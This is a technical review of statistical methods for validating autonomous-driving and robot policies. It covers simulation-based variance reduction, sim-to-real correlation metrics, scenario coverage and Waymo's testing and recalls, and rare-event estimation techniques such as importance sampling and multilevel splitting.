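Suppose a developer wants to know how close a policy comes to other vehicles at intersections, on average. Let F be the closest distance during one drive through an intersection. The obvious estimate is the average of F over n real drives. This estimate would vary from one set of n drives to the next, with variance Var(F)/n, where Var(F) is the variance of F between individual drives. Halving the typical error therefore takes four times as many drives.

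*Sim2Val*, the method of Luo and colleagues, reduces this variance with a control variate. This is a second quantity that varies with the first and is much cheaper to measure, in this case the same distance in simulation, G. The developer simulates the n situations from the real drives, plus k other situations that have no real result. The estimate is

(1/n) Σ (F_i − βG_i) + (1/k) Σ βG′_j,

where F_i and G_i are the real and simulated distances in pair i, G′_j is the simulated distance in the j-th situation without a real result, and β is a weight.

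The corrected estimate is the real average plus β times the difference between two simulated averages, the one for the k extra situations minus the one for the n pairs. If the paired situations had unusually large distances in simulation, they probably did on the road too, so the correction lowers the estimate. If the simulator overstates every distance by 2 metres, the estimate doesn't change, because the error cancels when one simulated average is subtracted from the other.

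The two sums come from different situations, so their variances add up to

(1/n)[Var(F) − 2β Cov(F, G) + β² Var(G)] + (1/k) β² Var(G),

where Var(G) is the variance of the simulated distance and Cov(F, G) is the covariance, which measures how strongly F and G vary together. Setting the derivative with respect to β to zero gives the best weight,

β = [k/(k + n)] × Cov(F, G)/Var(G).

With this weight, and with r = Cov(F, G)/√(Var(F) × Var(G)) for the correlation between real and simulated results, the variance of the estimate is

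(1/n)(1 − [k/(k + n)] r²) Var(F).

As the number of extra simulations grows, k/(k + n) approaches 1 and the fractional reduction in variance approaches r². Because r is squared, a moderate correlation reduces the variance only a little.

| Correlation r | Reduction in variance with unlimited simulation | Real drives needed instead of 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.07 | 0.5% | 995 |
| 0.5 | 25% | 750 |
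| 0.7 | 49% | 510 |
| 0.9 | 81% | 190 |
| 0.995 | 99% | 10 |

### Intersections and a four-legged robot

Luo and colleagues tested the method on real drives by a single policy and on reconstructions of those drives in an NVIDIA simulator. For intersections, they had n = 138 pairs and k = 781 extra simulations, and the real and simulated closest distances had a correlation of r = 0.995. With k/(k + n) at 0.85 and r² at 0.99, the formula gives a variance reduction of about 84%. They reported 82.9%, probably because they had to estimate the variances from limited samples. Without simulation, the same precision would have taken 807 real drives. On curvy roads, with 75 pairs and 423 extra simulations, the variance fell by 69.5%.

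The correction also moved the intersection estimate from 10.6 to 9.6 (presumably metres). This is an improvement only if the 781 extra situations come from the same mix of traffic as the 138 real drives. If engineers had picked busier intersections for the simulator, the shift would be an error. Luo and colleagues acknowledge that developers often seek out interesting or dangerous situations when they collect data, which breaks this assumption.

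The correlation of 0.995 shows that the simulator reproduces the scene, but it is much weaker evidence that the simulator reproduces the policy's mistakes. The distance to the nearest vehicle depends heavily on the amount of traffic, and an empty intersection gives a large distance both on the road and in simulation. NVIDIA cites a variance reduction of "up to 83%" as evidence that its simulator AlpaSim is realistic enough to improve real-world validation. That claim is fair for averages of this kind, although 83% is the best of the paper's four results.

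A measure closer to safety had a much lower correlation. On recorded intersection scenes from nuPlan, Luo and colleagues used open-loop tests, which take less computation, to improve estimates of closed-loop results. The correlation between the two kinds of test was about 0.43 for the rate of times-to-collision below 1 second. With their 565 pairs and 1,320 extra open-loop tests, the formula reduces the estimate's variance by only 13%. Both tests were simulations, so this result doesn't show how well either would predict near misses on the road.

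The method barely reduced the variance of the estimate for a four-legged robot. The researchers measured how far the robot's speed and direction differed from its commands over two seconds, in 200 matched pairs and 400 extra simulations. The correlation between real and simulated errors was 0.07, and the variance fell by 0.3%. They then used 50 of the pairs to train a small model that predicts the real error from the simulated error and the command. Its predictions had a correlation of 0.62 with the real errors. However, pairs used for training can't also be used in the estimate, and setting aside a quarter of them raises the variance by a third before the correction is applied, so the net reduction was about 6%.

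Luo and colleagues write that achieving this without simulation would have taken 38% more real tests. That figure compares 200 tests with 145 and leaves out the 50 used for training. With those included, the method needs 195 tests instead of 200. Even this small gain may not come from the simulator, since the model also received the command, which may be a better predictor than the simulator's output.

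The main limitation of the driving results is that they measure only two averages, the distance to the nearest vehicle and the distance from the lane's centre. A policy can keep a large average distance from other vehicles and still hit one. Luo and colleagues leave tail measures such as conditional value at risk for future work.

### Small samples and missing pairs

In *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators*, Badithela, Snyder and colleagues (2025) argue that Sim2Val's error margins can be too narrow because the method estimates the variance from the pairs, and that estimate may be too low when there are few of them. They tested this using one simulator in place of reality, and found signs that the margins contained the true average less often as they added simulations. Their own method fixes β at 1 and calculates margins that remain valid for small samples.

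With 60 matched pairs of simulated and real trials of a robot arm moving objects, the simulator reduced the number of real trials needed by over 25% for one policy and over 20% for another. The correlation between simulated and real results was 0.72 for the first policy and 0.59 for the second. The second policy started from four positions, one harder than the rest. Without the hard position, its correlation fell to −0.05 and the simulator saved no real trials. The simulator had distinguished the hard position from the easy ones, but it couldn't predict which objects the policy would fail to handle from the easy ones. A mature driving policy succeeds almost everywhere, so predicting its few remaining failures is more like predicting the robot's failures from the easy positions.

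A developer with a new version of a policy may have hardly any real drives to pair with simulated ones. *X4Val* (Luo, Watson and colleagues, 2026) trains a model on results from older versions, other regions or simulation, and uses its predictions as the control variate. Errors in the model do not bias the estimate, because those other results are used only for training and the estimate itself uses data from the conditions of interest.

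In one test, the researchers had results for five earlier versions of a driving policy and 200 results for the newest. The method reduced the variance by 38.4% compared with using the 200 results alone. In another, they used American results to help estimate a policy's planning error in Germany, and the variance fell by 15% to 20%. The first test used closed-loop simulation in place of real driving, and the second measured how far the policy's plans ended from the recorded position after three seconds, so the policy didn't drive a real car in either test. The researchers again leave tail risk for future work.

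### Comparing many policies at once

Robot arms are easier than cars to test both in simulation and in the real world, because a failed attempt to pick up a cup hurts nobody and researchers can repeat it dozens of times. They can therefore compare several policies, so each data point is now a policy rather than a single drive. For policy i, x_i is the success rate on the real robot and y_i is the success rate in simulation.

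Most studies report the Pearson correlation, which is the same r as before, applied to these success rates:

r = Σ(x_i − x̄)(y_i − ȳ) / √[Σ(x_i − x̄)² × Σ(y_i − ȳ)²],

where x̄ and ȳ are the averages over all policies. It equals 1 if the points lie on a rising straight line, however steep or shallow. A simulator that halves every policy's success rate still gets a perfect 1.

Many also report the mean maximum rank violation (MMRV), which measures how costly the simulator's ranking errors are. For each policy, it takes all the others that the simulator puts in the wrong order relative to it, and finds the largest real difference in success rate among them. It then averages these differences over all N policies:

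MMRV = (1/N) Σ_i max_j |x_i − x_j|,

where j covers only the wrongly ordered policies, and a policy with none contributes zero. The best possible value is 0.

Ranawaka, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *SimFoundry*, built simulated copies of real scenes from video. They tested five policies on four simpler tasks and three policies on three harder ones, with 25 real and 25 simulated attempts for each policy and task. These are the success rates on the harder tasks:

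| Task | π0, real / simulated | π0.5, real / simulated | GR00T N1.6, real / simulated | r | MMRV |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stack dishes | 100% / 34% | 100% / 64% | 40% / 0% | 0.883 | 0 |
| Put marker in drawer | 48% / 4% | 60% / 20% | 32% / 0% | 0.915 | 0 |
| Throw away trash | 20% / 0% | 48% / 4% | 0% / 0% | 0.910 | 0.067 |

In the trash task, the simulator gave π0 and GR00T N1.6 the same score, although π0 succeeded 20% of the time on the real robot. The formula counts this as an error for one of the three policies, so the MMRV is 0.20/3, or 0.067. In the dish task, the MMRV is perfect even though π0 succeeded in every real attempt and only a third of the simulated ones.

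Across the seven tasks, the correlation averaged 0.911 and the MMRV averaged 0.018. Each correlation is based on only three policies, and with so few, unrelated scores would reach 0.9 about one time in seven. The agreement is more convincing because it recurs across tasks.

Several other simulators have done as well or better. *RoboWorld* (2026), which generates the robot's camera images with a learned model, had a correlation of 0.989 across eight policies with a public leaderboard of real trials. *MolmoSpaces* (2026) had a correlation of 0.96 with results from 752 real picking tasks, but its estimates for opening and closing tasks were less certain because there were fewer real trials. *DREAM* (2026) reports correlations of 0.98 and 0.99 on two tasks with three policies, and no ranking errors.

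Results like these do not carry over from one simulator to another. *A Practical Recipe Towards Improving Sim-and-Real Correlation for VLA Evaluation* (2026) compares three simulators using the same five policies and nine tasks, with 1,115 real and 11,800 simulated attempts. The average correlation was 0.40 for SIMPLER (MMRV 0.128), 0.73 for VLA-Arena (MMRV 0.060) and 0.79 for REALM (MMRV 0.030). Briefly training the policies on data from REALM raised its correlation to 0.88, but the policies being tested were then slightly different from the originals. Too much of this training can hide how well a policy copes with unfamiliar conditions.

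Even simulators that rank policies well can overestimate or underestimate their success rates. In *DREAM*, simulated success was 7 to 14 percentage points too low in all but one case. *Interactive World Simulator for Robot Policy Training and Evaluation* (Wang, Syed and colleagues, 2026) tested four types of policy at different stages of training, from 20 matched starting positions on each of four tasks. Simulated and real scores correlated strongly, but the simulated scores tended to be slightly too high on three of the tasks, which creates false confidence.

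Agreement also gets worse when mistakes are hard to undo, and crashes are an extreme case. In *X2Real* (2026), the correlation fell from 0.96 for general tasks to 0.84 when precision tasks were included. In general tasks, the robot can make up for differences between simulation and reality by trying again. But if it misplaces a pair of glasses, the legs may fold, leaving it in a situation its training did not cover.

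### From tens of percent to one in a million

The robot policies in these studies often fail in 10% to 100% of their attempts. At such rates, a few dozen trials can show large differences, and a simulator can rank the policies correctly if it reproduces their most common mistakes. A driving policy ready for the road has few common mistakes left. Its crashes may come from an unusual object, a rare sensor fault or a driver who does something unexpected. A simulator that reproduces missed grasps very well may not reproduce any of these.

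High correlations also provide almost no evidence about rare failures. Suppose a policy has a dangerous fault that appears once in a million attempts on the real robot and never in simulation. The chance of seeing it in 1,115 real attempts is about 0.1%. If it did appear, it would lower one policy's success rate by a fraction of a percentage point and barely affect the correlation.

Matched drives could directly test how often a policy passes in simulation but fails on the road, but measuring rare failures requires many drives. By the 3/p rule, showing with 95% confidence that this happens in fewer than one in a million drives would take about 3 million matched drives without a single case.

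The control-variate correction has the same problem. Suppose F is 1 for a crash and 0 otherwise, and none of the 138 real drives ends in a crash. The measured covariance is then zero, which makes β zero, so the 781 extra simulations have no effect on the estimate. The method estimates a crash rate of zero with a variance of zero, which is far too confident.

With enough crashes, the correction would reduce the number of real drives needed, but millions would still be required. Estimating a rate of one crash per million drives to within 20% takes about 96 million real drives. A correlation of 0.9 between simulated and real outcomes would reduce this to about 18 million, plus a much larger number of simulations. If the simulator had the right overall crash rate, that correlation would require it to produce a crash in nine out of ten drives where the real car crashed.

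## Which situations are tested and how often they occur

Even a perfect simulator can't show how a policy fails in a situation that nobody has simulated. Estimating risk also requires data on how often each situation occurs. Developers have thorough methods for collecting known kinds of dangerous situations, and in a limited operating domain their libraries probably cover most of what a car encounters. It is much less clear how much harm comes from the situations they have missed. Waymo's recalls also suggest that developers can know about a situation and still not prevent failures in it.

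### Where scenarios come from

Crash databases are the obvious source of test situations. Investigators for the German database GIDAS reconstruct crashes in detail, in some cases including the vehicles' movements over the five seconds before the crash. But they only reconstruct crashes in which someone was injured, and five seconds may be too short to show whether a more careful policy would have avoided the situation altogether.

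Near misses are more common than crashes, and researchers can turn a recorded near miss into a simulated crash by removing the driver's evasive action. *Towards More Reliable Pre-Crash Virtual Safety Assessment* (Olleja, 2024) did this for 211 near misses between cars in the same lane, replacing the driver behind with one who never reacts. The near misses came from SHRP2, an American study in which more than 3,000 volunteers drove cars fitted with cameras and radar. The generated crashes were less severe than real ones from GIDAS, and automatic emergency braking prevented a larger share of them, so a braking system tested only on generated crashes would look better than it is. One reason is that Olleja used only near misses in which the car ahead braked. In more than half of the real crashes, the car ahead was stationary or moving more slowly and did not brake.

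Recordings from a developer's own fleet are the best source for exposure because they show ordinary traffic. *A Quantitative Method to Determine What Collisions Are Reasonably Foreseeable and Preventable* (2023) estimates exposure by counting how many times each type of scenario occurs per hour in driving data. This works if the data come from the intended operating domain and the scenario is common enough to count.

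Experts can combine road layouts, road users and manoeuvres to add situations that nobody has recorded, but they can only use elements they have thought of. Search algorithms, which vary the simulated traffic until the policy crashes, can find failures that experts would miss.

Whatever its source, each type of scenario has too many versions to test them all. If a car cuts in from the next lane, the outcome may depend on factors such as both cars' speeds, the gap, the angle, the road surface and the light. Eight such parameters with ten values each give 100 million combinations, which would take more than three years to simulate at one per second. With two more parameters, it would take about three centuries. Engineers call this the parameter explosion, and because of it they can test only a small sample.

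### What the standards ask for

Two international standards guide that choice. ISO 21448 covers safety of the intended functionality (SOTIF), which concerns hazards that arise even though nothing is broken, such as when a working camera system fails to recognise an overturned lorry. It sorts scenarios into four classes by whether they are known or unknown and hazardous or harmless. Developers should reduce the risk from the known hazardous ones and show that the unknown hazardous ones are rare enough to accept. The review *Is Scenario Generation Ready for SOTIF?* (2023) notes that the standard suggests 16 methods for evaluating the remaining risk. According to *Statistical Modelling of Driving Scenarios in Road Traffic using Fleet Data* (2024), the standard also states that the number of scenarios in a class does not measure the risk they pose.

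ISO 34502 sets out how to evaluate safety with scenarios. It groups the endless possible interactions into a finite number of categories, based on what can go wrong when the system perceives its surroundings, decides what to do and controls the vehicle. Developers can then aim either to keep hazardous behaviour below a maximum rate, such as once in a given number of hours, or to avoid every crash that a competent and careful human driver would avoid. Checking the rate requires exposure data, but comparing the system with a human driver in the same scenarios does not.

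### Waymo's Collision Avoidance Testing

Waymo's Collision Avoidance Testing relies mainly on comparison with a human driver. *Collision Avoidance Testing of the Waymo Automated Driving System* (Kusano, Beatty and colleagues, 2022) describes the testing, which covers conflicts that another road user starts and that require Waymo's car to brake or swerve urgently.

1. Engineers list possible conflicts by combining types of road user, starting and ending positions, manoeuvres, traffic signals and road features. They drop combinations that cannot lead to a conflict or that lie outside the operating domain.
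2. They compare the list with crash databases, recorded near misses and Waymo's own driving data, and add what is missing.
3. They group the scenarios by type of conflict and by who is involved. The group for vehicles cutting across the car's path, for example, includes left turns, right turns and straight crossings.
4. They build concrete versions. Most come from the staged track conflicts described earlier, and engineers may change the recorded positions or speeds to make them more dangerous. For conflicts that are too dangerous or impractical to stage, they simulate the sensor data.
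5. They run the new software through every scenario in simulation and count the collisions, and separately those likely to cause serious injury.
6. They run a reference driver, a model of a human who is sober and watching the road, through the same scenarios. The software passes if it does at least as well on both counts in every group.

When Waymo prepared to launch in San Francisco and central Phoenix, its engineers started from the scenario library they had built for the suburbs around Chandler, Arizona. They removed roundabouts, which the new operating domain did not include, and looked for new situations to add. Crowds of more than 20 pedestrians were 50 times more likely in San Francisco, so they staged scenes in which a pedestrian suddenly steps out of a crowd. The software passed the final test, which had more than 13,000 scenarios in 35 groups.

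Judging each group separately is a strength, because good results with cars cannot hide bad results with pedestrians. But the scenarios are not weighted by how often they occur, so by design the test does not produce a crash rate. The engineers also avoid adding many scenarios that the reference driver would handle easily or could not survive, since these don't help distinguish good driving from bad. As a result, a policy that collides in 2% of the scenarios might crash very often on the road or almost never.

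The lack of weights can also affect the comparison with the reference driver. Suppose a group has 100 scenarios, 10 common on the road and 90 rare. The reference driver collides in 2 of the common ones and 20 of the rare ones, while the policy collides in 6 and 12. The policy passes with 18 collisions against 22, even though it crashes three times as often in the common scenarios. Waymo uses the simulated deployments described earlier to estimate how often its cars would crash.

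Kusano and colleagues also checked how complete the library was by reviewing 419 road-test events in which a safety driver had taken over and simulation showed a collision in a conflict that someone else had started. The library did not cover 106 of these events (25%). In 46 of the 106, a vehicle left a parking space or driveway in a way the engineers had not included. They added scenarios for the missing events, but they would need to repeat the check with new events to find out how much was still missing.

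### Measuring coverage

The simplest measure of coverage is the share of parameter combinations that the developer has tested. If three parameters have ten values each, testing 400 of the 1,000 combinations gives 40% coverage. *Tree-Based Scenario Classification* (2023) applies the same idea to recorded drives, dividing the number of scenario classes that occurred by the total number in its model.

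Another approach measures how much of the operating domain the scenarios cover. De Gelder, Buermann and Op den Camp (2024), in *Coverage Metrics for a Scenario Database for the Scenario-Based Assessment*, label each scenario with tags for relevant features, such as a lorry nearby. They then check whether every category of scenario has at least n examples with every tag:

coverage = Σ min(n, N) / (n × number of tags × number of categories),

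where N is the number of examples for one pairing of tag and category, and the sum covers all pairings. With n = 10, one category and two tags, 25 examples with lorries and 4 in rain give (10 + 4)/20 = 70%. The surplus of lorries does not make up for the lack of rain.

Drone recordings of German motorways contained more than 200,000 scenarios in ten categories. With 18 tags and n = 10, coverage was 100%. But all 18 tags described the type, position or movement of vehicles, so the 100% figure did not measure whether the recordings covered roadworks or bad weather.

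A second measure, the share of recorded time that falls into at least one category, was only about 75%. Adding a category for driving with no vehicle ahead would have raised it to 100%. De Gelder and colleagues point out that a list of only two categories, driving on a motorway and driving elsewhere, would also give 100%. Coverage can therefore show gaps relative to a list of categories, but not whether the list is complete.

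The Good-Turing estimate addresses this problem by using the types that have occurred only once to estimate how common the unseen types are:

share of future events that are of a new type ≈ (types seen exactly once) / (all events seen).

If 300 types of event have each appeared exactly once in 10,000 events, about 3% of future events will be of a type not yet seen. To see why, suppose there are 1,000 rare types, and each accounts for one event in a million. Together they make up 0.1% of events. In a sample of 10,000 events, each has about a 1% chance of appearing, so about ten will appear, almost always once each. Dividing 10 by 10,000 gives 0.1%, which is about the share of events that belong to the roughly 990 types still unseen.

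The estimate assumes that future events come from the same mix as past ones, so a sample from Phoenix cannot show how many surprises to expect in a snowy city. It also depends on what counts as a type. Pal, Bhattacharya and Singh (2026), in *Blind-Spot Mass*, extended the method to types with few examples and tested it on 1,533 recordings from wearable motion sensors. Splitting the 14 recorded activities by the sensor's tilt and the intensity of movement produced 78 types. With an even finer division, about 95% of events belonged to types with fewer than five examples.

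Traffic situations can likewise be defined broadly, as in "a car cuts in", or narrowly, as in "a white van cuts in at dusk in the rain". The narrower definition is useful only if the policy might handle the white van differently, which is hard to know in advance for a learned policy. The estimate also counts events regardless of how much harm they cause, so the 3% could consist mostly of odd but harmless scenes, or it could include the worst crashes.

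### Generated crashes compared with real ones

*Synthetic vs. Real* (Song, Bensoussan and Mousavi) tested how closely generated scenarios resemble real crashes. It compared 282 automated-mode crashes that companies reported to California's Department of Motor Vehicles with 1,049 simulated collisions from the DeepScenario dataset. The dataset comes from a search for situations in which the driving software Apollo crashes on a simulated map of San Francisco.

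| | Real crashes | Generated crashes |
|---|---|---|
| Clear weather | 86.5% | 50.8% |
| Rain | 5.0% | 49.2% |
| Unusual road conditions, such as roadworks | 3.2% | 0% |
| Rear-end collision | 63.5% | 41.4% |
| Sideswipe | 17.4% | 34.6% |
| Collision with a pedestrian | 0.4% | 10.1% |

The search used sunshine and rain equally often, so the share of crashes in rain mostly reflects that setting. Testing more rain than a car would normally meet is sensible for finding failures, but the test proportions don't show how often cars drive in rain. A more serious problem is that the simulator could not represent construction or repair zones, where two of the real crashes happened, so the search could not have found those crashes.

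Song and colleagues also compared individual crashes by weather, lighting, road surface, road condition and type of collision. The generated crashes had 24 distinct combinations of these features, and 17 of them also occurred among the real crashes. This overlap is weak evidence for the researchers' conclusion that the generated crashes are similar to real ones, because the five features leave out how the vehicles moved. The opposite comparison matters more for coverage, and 23 of the 40 distinct combinations among the real crashes had no exact match among the generated ones. The study did not include real near-crashes, so it can't show whether the generated scenarios resemble those.

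### Whether the surprises run out

*Positive Trust Balance for Self-Driving Car Deployment* (2020) includes the safety engineer Philip Koopman's heavy-tail argument that developers may find and fix one surprise after another and still have many left. If most of the risk comes from a very large number of very rare situations, finding enough of them may cost more than any developer can afford. All the evidence about known hazards could then suggest that the car is safe when it is not.

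For example, suppose a policy meets a dangerous surprise once every 100,000 miles. These surprises could come from 10 types that each occur once per million miles, or from 10,000 types that each occur once per billion miles. Either way, a developer who drives 3 million test miles meets about 30 surprises and then fixes every type among them. If there are 10 types, this removes about 95% of the danger, and the car then meets a surprise only once every 2 million miles. If there are 10,000 types, it removes 0.3%, and the car still meets a surprise about once every 100,000 miles.

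The developer can tell the two worlds apart by looking for repeats. With 10 types, most of the 30 surprises are repeats and only one or two types appear exactly once, while with 10,000 types almost all 30 are different. The Good-Turing estimate, applied to the surprises alone, is about 5% in the first world and nearly 100% in the second, which matches the share of the danger that remains in each.

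Kusano and colleagues reply, in effect, that a scenario library converges on a representative set of conflicts if the operating domain is limited. A car that never uses freeways does not need to handle freeway roadworks, and two vehicles can cross paths at a junction in only a limited number of ways.

In *Assessing the Completeness of Traffic Scenario Categories for Automated Highway Driving Functions*, Roßberg, Neumeier and colleagues (2025) try to calculate when a library of scenario categories is complete. They treat the problem like collecting a full set of cards by drawing at random. A machine-learning model sorts motorway recordings into categories, and the researchers calculate how many scenarios they need to be confident of seeing every known category, plus a hypothetical unknown one whose probability they choose. By the 3/p rule, it would take about 30,000 scenarios to be 95% confident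 of seeing a single category that makes up 1 in 10,000 scenarios.

This shows that the goal is achievable for categories above a chosen frequency, but Koopman's argument is about rarer ones. The model also assigns every recording to the nearest existing category, so it may misclassify a new kind of situation as a familiar one.

Convergence is plausible for the broad types of conflict in a fixed domain. The evidence would be stronger if repeated checks like Waymo's showed the share of uncovered events falling from 25% towards zero without the engineers broadening their categories. The domain would also have to stay fixed, whereas Waymo added freeways to its service after 2022.

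### Construction zones and school buses

In June 2026, Waymo recalled nearly 4,000 cars after its cars had entered closed freeway construction zones more than a dozen times, as Miller (2026) reported in *Waymo recalls nearly 4,000 robotaxis after cars enter freeway work zones*. Some had driven past ramp closure signs, according to CBS News' *Waymo recalls thousands of robotaxis after some vehicles entered freeway construction zones*. Waymo paused its freeway service and updated the software.

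On November 11, California's Department of Motor Vehicles banned Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways. *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning* (Paoletto, 2026) describes the two incidents behind the decision. Three cars entered an active construction closure on Highway 101, and another car tried to pass highway patrol vehicles that were holding back traffic on Highway 280. The department said that cars kept entering construction zones despite corrective measures. Waymo replied that the Highway 101 incidents had caused no collisions or injuries. It also paused freeway rides in other states, and it had already stopped them in California once before that year, as Potter notes in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*.

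By November, the closed construction zone had become a known hazardous scenario in the sense of ISO 21448, and the fix had not fully dealt with it. The police traffic break looks more like the rare surprise that Koopman has in mind, although it is a routine police manoeuvre and an expert could have listed it in advance.

School buses may be a similar case. In December 2025, Waymo filed a recall for software that could let its cars pass stopped school buses with their red lights flashing or stop arms out. It had finished updating the cars on November 17. NHTSA, the US road safety agency, is now investigating whether the recall worked (Chen, 2026, *NHTSA investigates if Waymo robotaxis are still running school bus stop signs*). The agency's filing covers 2,895 vehicles, and most of the incidents NHTSA had identified happened after the update, according to Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo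 School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026). Waymo says it has received no citations since March. The investigation has not reached a conclusion, and the count is not adjusted for how many school buses the cars met. If they met many more after the update, the rate of incidents may have fallen even though most of them came later.

The reports on the ban and the recalls do not establish whether Waymo had simulated these situations beforehand. Collision Avoidance Testing, as Kusano and colleagues described it in 2022, would not have covered them. It did not include freeways and tested only conflicts that another road user starts, whereas a car that drives into a closure or past a school bus creates the danger itself. Waymo used other methods for such cases, including hazard analysis and simulated deployments, and may have extended its tests since then.

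The June recall, if nothing earlier, gave Waymo good reason to simulate construction closures. If Waymo did simulate them, the simulated closures may have differed from the real ones in their signs, cones or lighting, or the new software may have handled only closures similar to those in the earlier incidents. A score based only on collisions would not penalize a simulated car for driving through a closed work zone without touching anything, so the simulator must also mark the road as closed and penalize entering it.

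## Estimating crashes too rare to simulate directly

A developer with a complete scenario library who knows how often each situation occurs still needs the probability that the policy crashes to compute the risk sum. For a good policy, that may be one in a million per simulated drive, and running the simulator until enough crashes happen takes too long. Several methods make simulated crashes more frequent and then correct the estimate for the change. These methods simulate the crashes themselves, whereas extreme value extrapolation infers them from near misses. They can reduce the number of runs needed by a factor of thousands, but researchers have mostly checked the results against slower simulations, not against crashes on the road.

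### The cost of plain Monte Carlo

In plain Monte Carlo simulation, the developer draws each run at random from a model of natural traffic and divides the number of crashes by the number of runs, n. If the true chance of a crash is P, this estimate has a variance of P(1 − P)/n. Taking the square root and dividing by P gives the relative standard error,

√[(1 − P)/(nP)] ≈ 1/√(nP).

Estimating the probability of a crash with a relative standard error of 10% takes about 100 simulated crashes. If the probability is one in a million per run, that means about 100 million runs, which the developer would have to repeat for each new version of the software.

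### Importance sampling

Let x stand for everything random in a run, such as the speeds, the gaps and what the other drivers do. Let p(x) be its probability in natural traffic, and let I(x) be 1 if the policy crashes and 0 if it doesn't. The chance of a crash is then

P = Σ p(x) I(x).

Multiplying and dividing by a second distribution, q(x), changes nothing:

P = Σ q(x) × [p(x)/q(x)] × I(x).

The developer can therefore draw the runs from q, where dangerous situations are common, and count each crash as p(x)/q(x) crashes instead of one. The average stays correct as long as q gives some probability to every natural situation in which the policy could crash.

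Suppose a simulator has only two situations, and the test uses each in half of 20,000 runs.

| | Ordinary cut-in | Dangerous cut-in |
|---|---|---|
| Natural frequency, p | 0.9999 | 0.0001 |
| Frequency in the test, q | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Weight of a crash, p/q | 1.9998 | 0.0002 |
| Chance of a crash | 0 | 1 in 100 |
| Expected crashes in the test | 0 | 100 |
| Weighted crashes | 0 | 0.02 |

The estimate is 0.02/20,000, or one in a million, which matches the true rate (0.0001 × 0.01). With about 100 crashes, its relative standard error is about 10%. Plain Monte Carlo would need 5,000 times as many runs for the same precision.

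### Choosing q with the cross-entropy method

The ideal q contains only runs that end in a crash, in their natural proportions. Every crash would then have a weight of exactly P, so a single run would give the answer. But nobody can construct this distribution without already knowing P. The cross-entropy method looks for the closest approximation to it within a family of simple distributions:

1. Simulate a batch of runs from the current q, starting with natural traffic.
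2. Keep the most dangerous runs, for example the worst 10%.
3. Weight them by p/q and fit a new q to them.
4. Repeat until the runs kept are all crashes, then draw a fresh batch from the final q and calculate the weighted estimate.

For example, suppose a single number describes how aggressive a cut-in is. In natural traffic this number follows an exponential distribution with an average of 1, and the policy crashes whenever the number exceeds 14. The chance of a crash is then e^(−14), or about 0.8 in a million. In the first batch, the worst 10% of runs exceed 2.3 and average 3.3, so the new q has an average of 3.3. The second round raises the average to 8.6 and the third to 15. About 39% of the runs then end in a crash, and it takes roughly 1,900 runs to reach a relative standard error of 10%, compared with 120 million for plain Monte Carlo.

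Describing real traffic takes far more than one number. *Scalable End-to-End Autonomous Vehicle Testing via Rare-event Simulation* (O'Kelly, Sinha and colleagues, 2018) used 404 numbers just to describe how the other drivers behave. The paper had to limit how far q could move from natural traffic, partly to keep the drivers realistic and partly because the weights became numerically unstable.

### Multilevel splitting

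Multilevel splitting, also called subset simulation, needs no q. It divides the path to a crash into levels of increasing danger, such as ever lower times-to-collision, and multiplies the chances of getting from each level to the next:

P = P(level 1) × P(level 2, given level 1) × … × P(crash, given the last level).

The software keeps the runs that reached a level and makes slightly altered copies that also reach it. It then counts how many of the copies reach the next level. *SCARCE* (2026) gives 0.1 as the typical chance of reaching each next level, so six levels correspond to a probability of one in a million. If the runs at each level were independent, 5,400 per level, or about 32,000 in total, would give a relative standard error of 10%. In practice, more runs are needed because the copies resemble their originals.

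*From Research to Practice* (2026), a review that included practitioners, reports that companies already use similar techniques. The practitioners said the main limitation is the large number of variables in a scenario. The method also needs a measure of danger that rises as a crash approaches, so, like extreme value extrapolation, it can miss sudden failures such as not recognising a pedestrian.

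### Background traffic trained to cause crashes

The weight of a whole drive is the product of the factors p/q for every manoeuvre by every vehicle. A thousand factors of 0.99 multiply to about 0.00004, and a thousand factors of 1.01 to about 21,000, so a few drives with enormous weights can dominate the estimate.

In *Dense reinforcement learning for safety validation of autonomous vehicles*, Feng, Sun and colleagues (2023) avoid this by changing as little as possible. The other vehicles drive naturally, except that at selected moments one of them may make a dangerous manoeuvre. A neural network sets the probability of that manoeuvre based on the current situation. Because the rest of the driving is unchanged, most of the factors stay at or near 1.

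The researchers train the network by reinforcement learning. A drive without a crash earns zero, and a drive with a crash earns a penalty that grows with its weight. The network can reduce the penalty by making the crashes most likely in natural traffic common in the test, which lowers their weights. The expected penalty is the part of the estimate's variance that depends on q, so training makes the estimate more precise.

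Most moments in traffic are harmless and provide almost no information for this training, so Feng and colleagues discard them and train only on the critical ones, which is why they call the method dense. In a related task, where the network only had to cause crashes, this filtering removed 99.3% of the time steps. Ordinary reinforcement learning, which trained on every time step, failed to learn the task.

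On a 400-metre stretch of simulated two-lane motorway, the trained traffic caused a crash in about 1 of 310 drives, compared with 1 in 6.3 million in simulated natural traffic. After weighting, the two crash rates agreed within the precision of the test, as did the rates for separate types of crash. An earlier version, in which the network learned from traffic it controlled itself, underestimated the crash rate. The final version learns from drives generated by a fixed rule.

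### How large the speed-ups are

*Accelerated Evaluation of Automated Vehicles Safety in Lane Change Scenarios* (Zhao, Lam and colleagues, 2016) used the cross-entropy method to estimate how often a simulated car would hit a vehicle that cuts in ahead of it. The table compares its results with those of the two later studies.

| Study | System tested | Test environment | Baseline | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
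| Zhao and colleagues | Rule-based cruise control with emergency braking | Simulated cut-ins based on recorded lane changes | Miles of simulated natural driving | 2,770 for conflicts, 11,700 for crashes, 18,600 for injuries |
| O'Kelly and colleagues | Two learned policies, one mainly using laser scans and one using camera images | Photorealistic copy of 2 km of motorway, with five other cars | Plain Monte Carlo in the same simulator | 2 to 20 |
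| Feng and colleagues, simulation | Simulated automated vehicles | Motorways and a roundabout | Plain Monte Carlo in simulated natural traffic | About 900 to 2,400 |
| Feng and colleagues, test tracks | Real car running the open-source software Autoware | Two real tracks with virtual traffic | Number of drives in natural traffic for the same precision | About 160,000 and 180,000 |

These factors measure different things. In Zhao and colleagues' test for conflicts, importance sampling reduced the number of simulated cut-ins from 5,900 to 364, a factor of 16. The rest of the factor of 2,770 comes from not simulating the 7.6 miles of ordinary driving between cut-ins.

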